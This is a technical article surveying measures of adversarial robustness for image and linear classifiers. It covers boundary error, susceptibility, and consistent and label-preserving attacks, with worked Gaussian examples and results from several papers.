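| Weight on the signal | Natural error | Attack on the irrelevant value: boundary error | Attack on the irrelevant value: robust error | Attack on the signal: boundary error | Attack on the signal: robust error |
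|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 18.7 | 39.2 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 37.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

When the adversary attacks the irrelevant value, the best defence is to ignore that value. This also removes the classifier's mistakes on unattacked inputs, so natural, boundary and robust error all fall. When the adversary attacks the signal, each reduction in the signal's weight from 1 lowers boundary error. Robust error first falls from 38.3 to 37.2 percent, but then rises to 39.2 percent at a weight of 0.8, because natural error has grown by more than boundary error has shrunk.

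Real data usually contain a mixture of such directions. Tanner and colleagues therefore also consider two groups of input features, one easier to attack than the other. When training data are plentiful, shifting protection towards the weaker group lowers boundary error and raises natural error. They derive an exact condition under which robust error also falls, and this condition always holds if the adversary's budget is small enough. Protecting all features equally also works well in their model, because the same amount of protection has more effect on the weaker features.

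If all the features are alike, adversarial training makes hardly any difference once there is plenty of data. The gaps in natural error and robust error between standard and adversarial training then shrink at least as fast as the inverse of the number of training points per input value. In this model, adversarial training can help only if some features are safer to rely on than others.

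## Counting every point near the boundary, right or wrong

Boundary error counts only those changeable points that the classifier gets right. Boundary susceptibility also counts the ones it gets wrong, so it is the share of all inputs whose predicted label an adversary can change within the budget:

boundary susceptibility = Pr[ h(X′) ≠ h(X) for some X′ ]

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, call this quantity boundary volume. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call it stability risk.

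Susceptibility depends only on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, not on the true label Y, so a researcher can estimate it by attacking unlabelled photographs. For the same reason, it can't show whether the classifier is accurate. The linear classifiers on Gaussian data, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, all have the same susceptibility, measured as a percentage of all inputs.

| Cosine ρ | Correct and changeable (boundary error) | Wrong and changeable | Boundary susceptibility |
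|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 0 | 38.3 |
| 0.8 | 24.0 | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 38.3 |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Susceptibility doesn't distinguish the true rule from a classifier that does no better than chance.

In the example with 100 test points, correcting the 6 predictions that were both wrong and changeable raised boundary error from 20 to 26 percent, while susceptibility stayed at 26 percent.

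### Errors that a perturbation can correct

With two classes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right, so those 6 points are errors that a perturbation could correct. With more classes, a perturbation might just replace one wrong label with another, so the share of points with correctable errors is at most the share with wrong predictions that a perturbation can change.

Misclassified points tend to be closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes a network's prediction for each input. After ordinary training, the median was 0.00089 for correctly classified inputs and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.001 raised these medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005. The estimates come from attacks, so the true distances may be shorter, but the same pattern appeared in three other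 types of network. This is probably because a classifier makes most of its mistakes where the classes are hard to separate, which is also where its boundary lies.

The ratio of susceptibility to boundary error is therefore largest at small budgets. For the Gaussian classifier with ρ = 0.8, about half of the points very close to the boundary are misclassified, so susceptibility is about twice the boundary error at a tiny budget. At a budget of 0.5, it is 1.6 times as large.

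Tao and colleagues studied correctable errors as a security problem. A company usually checks a classifier's accuracy on test images before deploying it. Someone who wants a bad classifier to pass could alter those images slightly so that the classifier classifies them correctly. Tao and colleagues call the altered images hypocritical examples. They made them by using PGD to lower the loss on the true label instead of raising it.

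The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages of the test images, calculated from the accuracies they report on unaltered, adversarial and hypocritical images. The last column is the sum of boundary error and correctable errors.

| Network and training | Natural error | Boundary error | Correctable errors | Susceptibility (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
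| WideResNet, true labels | 4.59 | 95.41 | 4.59 | 100 |
| WideResNet, random labels | 89.79 | 10.21 | 89.79 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 15.92 | 32.10 | 12.84 | 44.94 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 18.95 | 27.73 | 14.12 | 41.85 |

The WideResNet trained on random labels has learned nothing useful, yet it classifies every hypocritical image correctly. Its susceptibility and robust error are both 100 percent, the same as for the network trained on true labels. Its boundary error is much lower, so by that measure the useless network looks far better. Natural error correctly identifies the better network. The share of correctable errors does too, but only because the attack corrected every mistake, which makes this share equal to natural error.

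The adversarially trained ResNet-18's mistakes are also less stable than its correct answers. The attacks changed 38 percent of its correct predictions and corrected 81 percent of its wrong ones. Tao and colleagues found that pushing a misclassified image to its true label is much easier than pushing it to another chosen label. Many misclassified images must therefore lie close to the region that the network assigns to their true class.

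Adversarial training targets robust error, which counts a wrong prediction once whether or not a perturbation could correct it. The TRADES penalty ignores the true label, so Tao and colleagues expected it to make wrong predictions more stable than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of errors that the attack could correct from 81 to 75 percent. But TRADES also made more errors in total, so the number of correctable errors rose slightly.

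Correctable errors can also be useful. Yan and Weng treat a short distance to the boundary as a warning that a prediction may be wrong, and their training method strengthens this warning. The method trains the network on the worst perturbed version of each image the network classifies correctly and on the most favourable perturbed version of each image it misclassifies. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen misclassified image had a shorter estimated distance than a randomly chosen correct one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent after ordinary training, and accuracy stayed about the same. A designer who uses this warning wants errors to lie close to the boundary, even though each such error adds to susceptibility.

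### A two-sided bound on robust error

If an adversary can change a prediction, either the old label or the new one must be wrong. Every changeable point therefore adds to robust error, so robust error is never below susceptibility. The upper limit is still natural error plus susceptibility. In the example with 100 test points, these limits are 26 and 36 percent, and the robust error is 30 percent.

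*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves a related bound for two classes when the labels are partly random. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier then makes some errors, and the bound leaves them out. Ordinary excess risk is a classifier's natural error minus the natural error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Adversarial excess risk is the classifier's robust error minus the same quantity. For every classifier, distribution and budget,

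½ (ordinary excess risk + susceptibility) ≤ adversarial excess risk ≤ ordinary excess risk + susceptibility

The proof treats each input separately. Let η be the probability that the input's label is positive, and let Δ be the distance between η and ½. The more probable label is wrong with probability ½ − Δ and the less probable label with probability ½ + Δ, so choosing the less probable label adds 2Δ to the risk at that input.

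If no permitted perturbation changes the prediction, the adversary has no effect, and the two kinds of excess risk are equal. If some perturbation does change it, the adversary can produce either label and so can always cause an error. The robust error at that input is 1, and the excess is 1 − (½ − Δ) = ½ + Δ. This gives four cases:

| Prediction | Adversarial excess risk | Ordinary excess risk + susceptibility |
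|---|---|---|
| Stable, more probable label | 0 | 0 |
| Stable, less probable label | 2Δ | 2Δ |
| Changeable, more probable label | ½ + Δ | 1 |
| Changeable, less probable label | ½ + Δ | 1 + 2Δ |

Since Δ is between 0 and ½, the middle column is never larger than the last column and never less than half of it. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

In the Gaussian example the true rule makes no errors, so the excess risks equal the natural and robust errors. The table shows where the robust error falls between the two limits, in percent.

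| Cosine ρ | Lower limit | Robust error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| 0.8 | 29.4 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| 0 | 44.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 |

The true rule reaches the upper limit because it classifies all its changeable points correctly. A classifier would reach the lower limit if every label were decided by a fair coin toss. Its ordinary excess risk would then be zero, and its adversarial excess risk would be half its susceptibility.

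Adversarial excess risk exactly equals ordinary excess risk plus boundary error. Replacing boundary error with susceptibility gives a bound that can be loose by a factor of up to two, but susceptibility doesn't depend on the labels, so a mathematician can limit it by studying the shape of the decision boundary alone. The looseness doesn't matter when studying how fast errors shrink as training data grow, but it would matter a great deal when comparing the leading CIFAR-10 models, whose robust errors differ by far less than a factor of two.

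### Erasing or keeping a small region

The same paper uses the bound to calculate the minimum increase in error that an adversary forces on any classifier. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the more probable label switches within a short stretch of width w. A classifier can either predict one label throughout the stretch, which erases the switch, or predict both labels, which retains it.

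Erasing adds more ordinary excess risk the further η moves from ½ within the stretch. If η has smoothness β, with β at most 1, it can change by about w^β over a distance w. An erasing classifier predicts the less probable label on a region about w wide, which adds about w × w^β = w^(β+1) to ordinary excess risk. A retaining classifier has a decision boundary inside the stretch, so at least about ε of the inputs are changeable. For every classifier, the sum of ordinary excess risk and the share of changeable inputs is therefore at least the smaller of w^(β+1) and ε, up to a constant factor.

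For example, if β = 1 and the budget is 0.01, the two penalties are equal at a width of 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Erasing any region less than about ten times as wide as the budget therefore carries a smaller penalty than keeping it, even if the classifier can locate the region exactly.

The total added error depends on how many such stretches there are. The paper limits their number by assuming that the share of inputs with η within t of ½ is at most about t^α. With α = ½ and β = 1, there can be about three stretches of width 0.1, which together add about 0.03 to the error. For these values of α and β, the worst-case added error is proportional to ε^(3/4), which shrinks more slowly than ε. If αβ is greater than 1, the added error is proportional to ε.

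More training data reduces the statistical error but not the error added by the adversary, which remains even for someone who knows the whole distribution. When there are several input values, the statistical error depends on an average of the smoothness in all directions, while the error added by the adversary depends only on the least smooth direction.

### What an accuracy requirement costs

A designer may not want to give up much natural accuracy for robustness, so let τ be the largest ordinary excess risk they accept. The paper derives the lowest adversarial excess risk under this limit, for β at most 1 in the least smooth direction and αβ below 1. The table gives the adversary's contribution for one input value, α = ½, and β = 1, again ignoring constant factors. It leaves out the statistical error, and τ can't be smaller than that error.

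| Accepted ordinary excess risk (τ) | Adversary's contribution | Example with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε^(3/2) | ε^(1/2) | 0.1 for τ up to 0.001 |
| From ε^(3/2) to ε^(3/4) | ε / τ^(1/3) | 0.05 at τ = 0.008 |
| Above ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 for τ above 0.03 |

When the limit τ is tight, the classifier can't erase even narrow regions, so its boundary stays long and many points remain changeable. In the middle range, each increase in τ allows it to erase wider regions, which lowers the adversary's contribution. Above that range, raising τ no longer helps because the classifier has already erased every region that is better erased than kept.

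The paper considers a case where the budget shrinks as the number of training points n grows, with ε = n^(−1/2). A classifier chosen for robustness can reach an adversarial excess risk of order n^(−3/8). One that must also achieve the best possible rate for ordinary excess risk, which is n^(−1/2) here, can reach only n^(−1/3). The second adversarial risk is larger by a factor of order n^(1/24), which grows without limit but very slowly. It is about 1.8 for a million training points and reaches 2 at about 17 million. The proof therefore establishes a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but a mild one in this case.

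A simulation with 3,000 training points shows the same three ranges. The more probable label flips in two narrow regions, each about 0.1 wide, and the perturbation budgets run from 0.02 to 0.08. As the accepted ordinary excess risk rises, adversarial excess risk stays nearly constant, then falls, then levels off.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) measures the sacrifice made for robustness by how far the decision boundary moves. It compares the classifier with the lowest robust error to the Bayes-optimal one. If the class probabilities cross at a nonzero slope and the classifier can take any shape, the two boundaries are at most order √ε apart, or order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth enough.

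### Choosing a model by natural error

Ordinary model selection can raise susceptibility without anyone noticing. In another simulation from *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, each classifier has 400 data points for training and selection, and the probability of a positive label at x is ½ + ¼(2x − 1)|2x − 1|. The more probable label switches only once, at ½, but near that point the two labels are almost equally likely. The experimenters fitted classifiers with different amounts of smoothing, then chose one by natural error on held-out data and another by robust error.

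As the budget grew, susceptibility rose sharply for classifiers chosen by natural error but stayed much lower for those chosen by robust error. Choosing by robust error raised ordinary excess risk modestly, and only at larger budgets.

For example, suppose a classifier switches correctly at ½ but also predicts the wrong label between 0.55 and 0.60. This mistake adds only about 0.06 percentage points to its natural error, too little to detect on a small held-out set. But it creates two more places where the prediction switches, so with a budget of 0.02, susceptibility rises from 4 to 12 percent.

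### Learning with a guaranteed boundary volume

An accurate classifier can have far more points near its boundary than necessary, so some learning algorithms limit boundary volume separately from error. Lange and Vasilyan do this for halfspaces, which are two-class linear classifiers. The boundary volume of a halfspace on standard Gaussian inputs is at most about 0.8 times the ℓ2 budget.

The usual fast learner for halfspaces fits a polynomial to the labels and returns a classifier that predicts according to whether the polynomial is above a threshold, rather than a halfspace. The classifier's natural error is close to that of the best halfspace, but nothing in the method limits its boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of a classifier that multiplies many input values together and predicts the sign of the product. An adversary can flip the prediction by pushing any one of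 those values across zero. With 100 standard normal values and a budget of 0.01, the adversary can flip the prediction for 55 percent of inputs, compared with 0.8 percent for a halfspace.

Their algorithm keeps the accuracy and adds a limit on boundary volume. Both of the papers on learning algorithms write ε for the accuracy target, but here τ is the target and ε remains the perturbation budget. For d input values, the algorithm guarantees

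natural error ≤ that of the best halfspace + O(τ)

boundary volume ≤ O(ε + τ)

in time d^Õ(1/τ²). The O hides constant factors, and the Õ also hides logarithmic ones. The labels can follow any pattern. The inputs must come from a subgaussian isotropic log-concave distribution, which means roughly that the density has a single peak or plateau, thin tails and the same variance in every direction. The standard Gaussian is one example.

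The algorithm first fits a polynomial while limiting how often random noise changes the prediction. Random noise is easier to handle than a worst-case perturbation, but it can miss small regions where the prediction differs from its surroundings. Even if very few inputs fall in these regions, an adversary may be able to move many inputs into them. A corrector therefore adds noise to each input many times and switches the predicted label if the noise changes it too often, which removes these regions.

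A user can check the classifier's robustness without trusting whoever trained it. A verifier can use the classifier's fixed structure to test whether any permitted perturbation changes the prediction at a given input. If the classifier came from the algorithm, the verifier confirms robustness on all but an O(ε + τ) share of inputs. For a deterministic verifier, the proof assumes that randomness never makes algorithms much faster, as many computer scientists believe. The check uses no labels, so it can't confirm the classifier's accuracy.

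*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extends the guarantee from halfspaces to any class of robust classifiers, but only for Gaussian inputs. It measures robustness by a number K such that the boundary volume is at most Kε for every budget ε. The table lists upper limits on K, up to constant factors, for some classes of shapes that a classifier might label positive.

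| Shape of the positive region | K |
|---|---|
| Ball | 1 |
| Intersection of m halfspaces | √(log m) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m |
| Convex set in d dimensions | d^(1/4) |

Their algorithm returns a classifier with boundary volume O(Kε) and natural error at most τ above that of the best classifier with this K. It runs in time d^Õ(K²/τ²) if Kε is no larger than about τ, and at most d^Õ(K²/τ⁴) otherwise.

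The earlier corrector fails for these wider classes. Suppose the positive region is a thin band between two parallel planes that are a hundredth of the budget apart. Random noise moves nearly every point in the band outside it, so the corrector relabels the band as negative. If the band contains more inputs than the classifier is allowed to get wrong, the corrected classifier misses the accuracy target.

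The new algorithm avoids the corrector by giving the polynomial an extra input a, which roughly represents distance to the boundary. The polynomial's value at a = 0 is the score that decides the label. For nearly all inputs, a constraint on the polynomial's slopes ensures that the scores an adversary can reach lie between a lower limit, its value at a = −ε, and an upper limit, its value at a = ε. If the classification threshold lies outside these limits, no permitted perturbation changes the label. If the threshold is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls between the limits is at most the distance between them, so keeping that distance small on average also keeps boundary volume small. The labels affect only the accuracy part of the calculation.

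This guarantee is compatible with the trade-off in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. Lange and colleagues compare their result with the most accurate classifier that has a given K. The trade-off is relative to the Bayes-optimal classifier, whose boundary may be so irregular that every classifier with a small K is much less accurate.

Together, the limits on natural error and boundary volume also limit robust error. But both algorithms are too slow to be more than theoretical results for now. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the running time with K = 1 and τ = 0.1 is on the order of 3,072 to the power of 100, even without the hidden factors.

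## Leaving out perturbations that change the true label

Some inputs lie so close to the border between two classes that a permitted perturbation changes the correct label. Boundary error and robust error then count an error even for a classifier that follows the true rule, as in the striped example.

In the Gaussian linear example, the true label is the sign of a score v. If an input has v = 0.3, an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move it to v = −0.1, where the true label is negative and the true rule correctly predicts "negative". The adversary can do the same to every input within 0.5 of the border. The true rule's boundary error and robust error are therefore both 38.3 percent, although it labels every input correctly.

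### Consistent attacks

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio and colleagues remove these cases by restricting the adversary. They assume that the labels depend on a true score g(x), such as v. A perturbation δ within the budget is a consistent attack on the input x if it meets two conditions:

- the model's predicted label at x + δ differs from its predicted label at x
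- the true score stays the same, so g(x + δ) = g(x)

A perturbation that changes both the prediction and the true score is an inconsistent attack. People still see a panda in the altered panda photograph, so that attack is consistent. An alteration that made the picture look like a different animal would be inconsistent.

The restricted versions of the two errors are

consistent robust error = Pr[ h(X + δ) ≠ Y for some δ within the budget with g(X + δ) = g(X) ]

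consistent boundary error = Pr[ h(X) = Y, and h(X + δ) ≠ Y for some such δ ]

As before, the first is the second plus natural error. The restricted adversary has fewer perturbations to choose from, so

0 ≤ consistent boundary error ≤ consistent robust error ≤ robust error

Ordinary boundary error has no fixed place in this order. The true rule has a boundary error of 38.3 percent and a consistent robust error of zero, while a classifier that does no better than chance has a boundary error of 19.1 percent and a consistent robust error of 69.1 percent.

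### What a consistent adversary can do to a linear classifier

When the true score is w·x, a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. A consistent attack therefore requires w·δ = 0, so δ must be perpendicular to the true weights.

Suppose again that the true weights w and the model's weights ŵ both have ℓ2 length 1, and that ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The model's weights are then ρw plus a component perpendicular to w, which has length √(1 − ρ²). A consistent perturbation has no effect through the ρw part, so the adversary can use only the perpendicular component. This limits the shift in the model's score to ε√(1 − ρ²), compared with ε for an unrestricted adversary. In effect, the restriction multiplies the budget by √(1 − ρ²), and the earlier integral for boundary error becomes

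consistent boundary error = ∫₀^(ε√(1−ρ²)) 2φ(t) Φ(at) dt

For ρ = 0.8, the factor is 0.6, so a budget of 0.5 has an effective size of only 0.3. The table shows the consistent errors alongside the earlier results, in percent.

| Cosine ρ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 44.4 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
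| 0 | 50 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 19.1 | 69.1 |

(The middle row's ordinary errors don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The true rule has no perpendicular component, so a consistent adversary can't change any of its predictions. The classifier with ρ = 0 has only a perpendicular component, so the restriction doesn't weaken the adversary. The two consistent measures rank these three classifiers in the same order, whereas ordinary boundary error and robust error rank them in opposite orders.

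This agreement doesn't extend to all linear classifiers. At the same budget, a classifier with ρ = 0.3 has a consistent boundary error of 19.4 percent, slightly more than the uninformed classifier's 19.1, although its consistent robust error is about nine points lower. The two measures also disagree again at large budgets. With a budget of 2, consistent boundary error is 57.0 percent for ρ = 0.8 and 47.7 percent for ρ = 0. The order of these two classifiers switches at a budget of about 1.4. With an unlimited budget, a consistent adversary can change every prediction of any classifier with ρ below 1, so the classifier's consistent boundary error approaches its natural accuracy, and more accurate classifiers again have higher boundary error. The true rule is the only exception, because both of its consistent errors are zero at every budget.

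Vilucchio and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the restriction can lower robust error. For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, consistent robust error is at least the shrink factor times ordinary robust error. With ρ = 0.8, this lower bound is 0.6 × 44.4, or about 26.7 percent, and the actual consistent robust error is 34.1 percent.

### Other norms

For a general norm, a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

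ε × (smallest dual norm of ŵ − μw over all numbers μ) ≥ |ŵ·x|

The condition for an unrestricted attack has the dual norm of ŵ in place of the bracket. The two conditions differ because here w·δ is zero, so subtracting μw from the model's weights, for any μ, doesn't change the effect of δ on the score. Each μ therefore gives an upper limit on what the adversary can do, and the adversary can achieve the lowest of these limits.

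In the earlier example, the model had weights 3 and 4 and a score of 2, and an unrestricted ℓ∞ adversary needed a budget of about 0.29 to change the label. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 2. The best choice is then μ = 2, which leaves weights of 1 and 0, with an ℓ1 norm of 1. A consistent ℓ∞ adversary therefore needs a budget of 2, about seven times as much. One attack of this size lowers the first input value by 2 and raises the second by 1. This changes the model's score by −6 + 4 = −2, which brings it to zero, and leaves the true score unchanged because −2 + 2 = 0.

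In the ℓ2 norm, the smallest remainder is always the perpendicular component. Here it is (0.8, −0.4), with a length of about 0.89, so the required budget rises from 0.4 to about 2.24. Using the same component for the ℓ∞ adversary would give the wrong answer, because its ℓ1 norm is 1.2 and the smallest remainder has an ℓ1 norm of 1.

The condition suggests two ways to protect a linear classifier. One is to bring the direction of its weights closer to that of the true weights, which mostly depends on having enough data. The other is to penalise the dual norm of the weights during training, since the remainder can't exceed that norm.

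For Gaussian inputs, the condition also gives the share of inputs on which a consistent attack exists:

2Φ(ε × smallest remainder / standard deviation of the model's score) − 1

This measure is boundary susceptibility with the adversary restricted to consistent attacks. At a budget of 0.5, it is 23.6 percent for ρ = 0.8 and zero for the true rule. Without the restriction, it is 38.3 percent for both.

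The standard deviation matters when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Two models can have equally long perpendicular components, with inputs varying a lot along the first model's component and hardly at all along the second's. The second model's scores are then less spread out, so more of its inputs lie within the adversary's reach. Vilucchio and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations with up to 1,024 input values.

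### Many input values and more data

Consistent attacks become very easy when there are many input values and the budget stays a fixed fraction of the input's length. Suppose a typical input has an ℓ2 length of about 1, the budget is 0.1, and the cosine is 0.5. The formula then gives a consistent attack on 22 percent of inputs with 10 input values, and on over 99 percent with 1,000. This happens because the model's score depends on the input's component in a single direction. That component is a smaller part of the total length when there are more directions, but the adversary can still use the whole budget in that direction.

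To get informative results in high dimensions, Vilucchio and colleagues therefore let the budget shrink as the number of input values d grows. They write ε̃ for the scaled budget, which is ε√d for the ℓ2 norm and εd for the ℓ∞ norm. They then let d and the number of training points grow together in a fixed ratio. For noiseless labels and a classifier trained with ℓ2 perturbations, the errors approach

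consistent robust error = Pr[ sign(z₁)z₂ < ε̃A ]

consistent boundary error = Pr[ 0 < sign(z₁)z₂ < ε̃A ]

Here z₁ is the true score and z₂ is the model's score. They are jointly normal with variances 1 and τ and covariance m. The product sign(z₁)z₂ is positive when the prediction is right, and its size says how far the adversary would have to push the score. A is the distance that a scaled budget of 1 can push it:

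- A = √(τ − m²) for an ℓ2 adversary
- A = √(2/π) × √(τ − m²), or about 0.80 times as much, for an ℓ∞ adversary

For ordinary robust error, τ replaces τ − m² in both expressions. Setting τ = 1 and m = ρ in the ℓ2 case recovers the formula behind the table. In a trained classifier, τ and m depend on the loss function, the penalty on the weights, the training budget and the amount of data. Their values come from solving a system of equations numerically.

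Vilucchio and colleagues find that ℓ2 attacks cause more errors than ℓ∞ attacks. For any given classifier, this follows from their scaling, because every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget for the same ε̃.

They compared the formulas with ten simulations of ordinary training on 500 input values and 500 training points. The formulas matched the simulations well, even though they describe infinitely many input values. A consistent ℓ2 adversary needed a scaled budget of about 1 to flip half of the labels, while an unrestricted adversary needs only about 0.67 to flip half of any linear classifier's predictions on these inputs.

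All the errors fell as the number of training points per input value increased. Robust error and consistent robust error started at the same value, but consistent robust error fell faster. The shrink factor explains both observations. A classifier trained on almost no data has a cosine near zero, so the restriction makes no difference. As the cosine approaches 1, consistent robust error approaches zero, but ordinary robust error can't fall below the true rule's value, which is 38.3 percent at a scaled ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Most of the remaining ordinary robust error came from inputs whose true label the adversary can change, so looking at that error alone could suggest that more data had stopped helping.

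Consistent attacks don't disappear completely with a finite amount of data. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimate has a cosine below 1 with them. Exact recovery is possible in some other cases, for instance when most of the true weights are zero and there are enough training points.

### Keeping the score or keeping the label

A perturbation can change the true score without changing the true label. Suppose that each input is a single number, which is also its true score. The true label is positive above 0, but the model predicts "positive" only above 0.3. An adversary who moves an input from 0.4 to 0.2 causes a mistake, because the true label is still positive. This isn't a consistent attack, however, because the true score has changed. Every nonzero perturbation changes the true score in this example, so consistent boundary error is zero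 for every classifier, no matter how bad its threshold is.

Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is stricter than requiring the true label to stay the same. They describe the consistent errors as lower bounds on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations, and ordinary robust error as an upper bound. They suggest extending the work by allowing small changes in the true score.

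An earlier definition uses the label directly. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, judge perturbations with a base classifier, which for photographs is human vision. Their adversarial risk is the share of points that meet three conditions for some perturbation within the budget:

1. The model and the base classifier agree on the original input.
2. The base classifier gives the perturbed input the same label as the original.
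3. The model gives the perturbed input a different label.

If the base classifier is the true rule, this is boundary error restricted to label-preserving perturbations. Adding natural error gives a label-preserving robust error. On the striped data with a budget of 0.1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has a label-preserving robust error of 0, compared with an ordinary robust error of 1. The always-positive classifier has an error of 1/2 on both measures.

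Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain why several theoretical papers found an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness, even though people seem to achieve both. They consider training that minimises natural error plus λ times adversarial risk, with no restriction on the classifier's form. If the base classifier is Bayes-optimal, every solution is too, whatever the value of λ, because the base classifier has the lowest possible natural error and zero adversarial risk.

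When ordinary boundary error replaces adversarial risk, the result needs the margin condition that no permitted perturbation of any data point changes the Bayes-optimal label. If no Bayes-optimal rule meets this condition, a large enough λ leads to solutions that aren't Bayes-optimal. An experiment tested this with inputs spread evenly over two squares whose nearest edges are 2 apart. The more common label in each square has a probability of 0.7, so the lowest possible natural error is 30 percent. Linear classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 1 reached this minimum. Above 1, which is half the gap between the squares, natural error rose when λ was large.

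### Using the true label of the perturbed input

Another approach lets the adversary change the true label but checks the model against the new one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the model's prediction on the perturbed input:

- Prediction-change risk compares it with the model's prediction on the original input. This is boundary susceptibility.
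- Corrupted-instance risk compares it with the true label of the original input. This is robust error.
- Error-region risk compares it with the true label of the perturbed input.

They recommend error-region risk because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the model is wrong about the perturbed input. All three give the same value if the model classifies every original input correctly and no permitted perturbation changes a true label, but neither assumption holds in general.

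Even error-region risk can be high for an accurate classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are random strings of n bits, all equally likely, with a classifier that is wrong on 1 percent of them. An adversary who can change about 1.17√n bits of each string, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000, can raise the error-region risk to 50 percent. This holds for any true labeling rule and any classifier with that error rate. These changes may also alter the true label, so the theorem doesn't show that the classifier is vulnerable to consistent attacks.

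The table compares the definitions on the Gaussian classifiers at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The values are newly calculated percentages of inputs. The table includes a nearly perfect classifier, with a natural error of 1 percent and a cosine of about 0.9995.

| Measure | True rule | ρ ≈ 0.9995 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary susceptibility | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Robust error | 38.3 | 38.3 | 44.4 | 69.1 |
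| Error-region risk | 0 | 39.2 | 56.3 | 81.0 |
| Label-preserving robust error | 0 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 69.1 |
| Consistent robust error | 0 | 1.7 | 34.1 | 69.1 |

The last three measures are all zero for the true rule, but they differ greatly for the nearly perfect classifier. Its boundary crosses the true boundary at an angle of 1.8 degrees, so it misclassifies the inputs in two thin wedges between them. For many inputs, the adversary can move the input into a wedge, close to the true boundary, without changing its true label. Label-preserving robust error counts these attacks. Consistent robust error leaves them out because moving an input towards the true boundary changes its true score.

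For classifiers with ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, the label-preserving boundary error is

Φ(ε) − ½ + (½ − natural error)(1 − exp(−ε²/2))

The first part, Φ(ε) − ½, covers inputs whose nearest point on the model's boundary borders a wedge of misclassified points that share the input's true label. The rest covers inputs whose nearest such points are where the two boundaries cross. At a budget of 0.5, the formula gives 24.9 percent for the nearly perfect classifier, 22.6 percent for ρ = 0.8, and 19.1 percent for ρ = 0. Restricting the adversary to label-preserving perturbations therefore doesn't remove the reversal between boundary error and robust error for imperfect classifiers. The two measures agreed in the earlier table because of the stricter condition on the score.

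The jump from zero to 24.9 percent also shows a practical limit of the theorem on Bayes-optimal solutions, since a classifier can have nearly the lowest natural error and still have a high adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues prove an extreme case for data in which only a few input features carry information about the label. Putting a very small weight on each of the many irrelevant features raises natural error by at most two percentage points, but it lets an ℓ∞ adversary achieve an adversarial risk of at least 95 percent. The budget the adversary needs shrinks as the number of irrelevant features grows. The adversary has to change only those features, which have no weight in the true score, so this attack also leaves the true label unchanged.

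Label-preserving robust error is the better measure for someone defending a system, who cares about any mistake an adversary can cause without changing the correct answer, including one in a thin wedge. Consistent boundary error is more useful for finding out how far a model relies on features unrelated to the label.

### When the true rule is unknown

All of these restricted measures require knowing the true label or score at perturbed inputs, but nobody has a formula for some labels, such as whether a photograph shows a frog.

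The RobustBench budgets are intended to be too small to change any true label. If they are, then label-preserving robust error, error-region risk and ordinary robust error are equal, and the leaderboard's figures need no correction. Consistent robust error can still be lower. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails the margin condition at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. They considered it an open question whether the condition holds at the budgets researchers normally use.

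Researchers could also ask people to label the successfully attacked images. They could then count only the attacks after which people still give the original label and add natural error, which would give a lower bound on label-preserving robust error. The true value could be higher because a different perturbation might have fooled the model without changing the label. Ordinary robust error, measured with an ideal adversary, would give the upper bound. Labeling the attacked images for a whole test set would be slow, but a random sample of them would show whether the bounds are far apart.

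An easier option is to use another model in place of the true rule. Suggala and colleagues propose a "teacher" network trained on plenty of labelled data from a related domain. Vilucchio and colleagues use a trained linear teacher to test their theory on two pairs of image classes: handwritten 0s and 1s, and sandals and ankle boots. They convert each image into 784 random features and train the teacher on those. The teacher supplies the labels for training and testing the second model, so it is the true rule by construction. When they varied the model's size, the results followed the same general pattern as in their Gaussian model.

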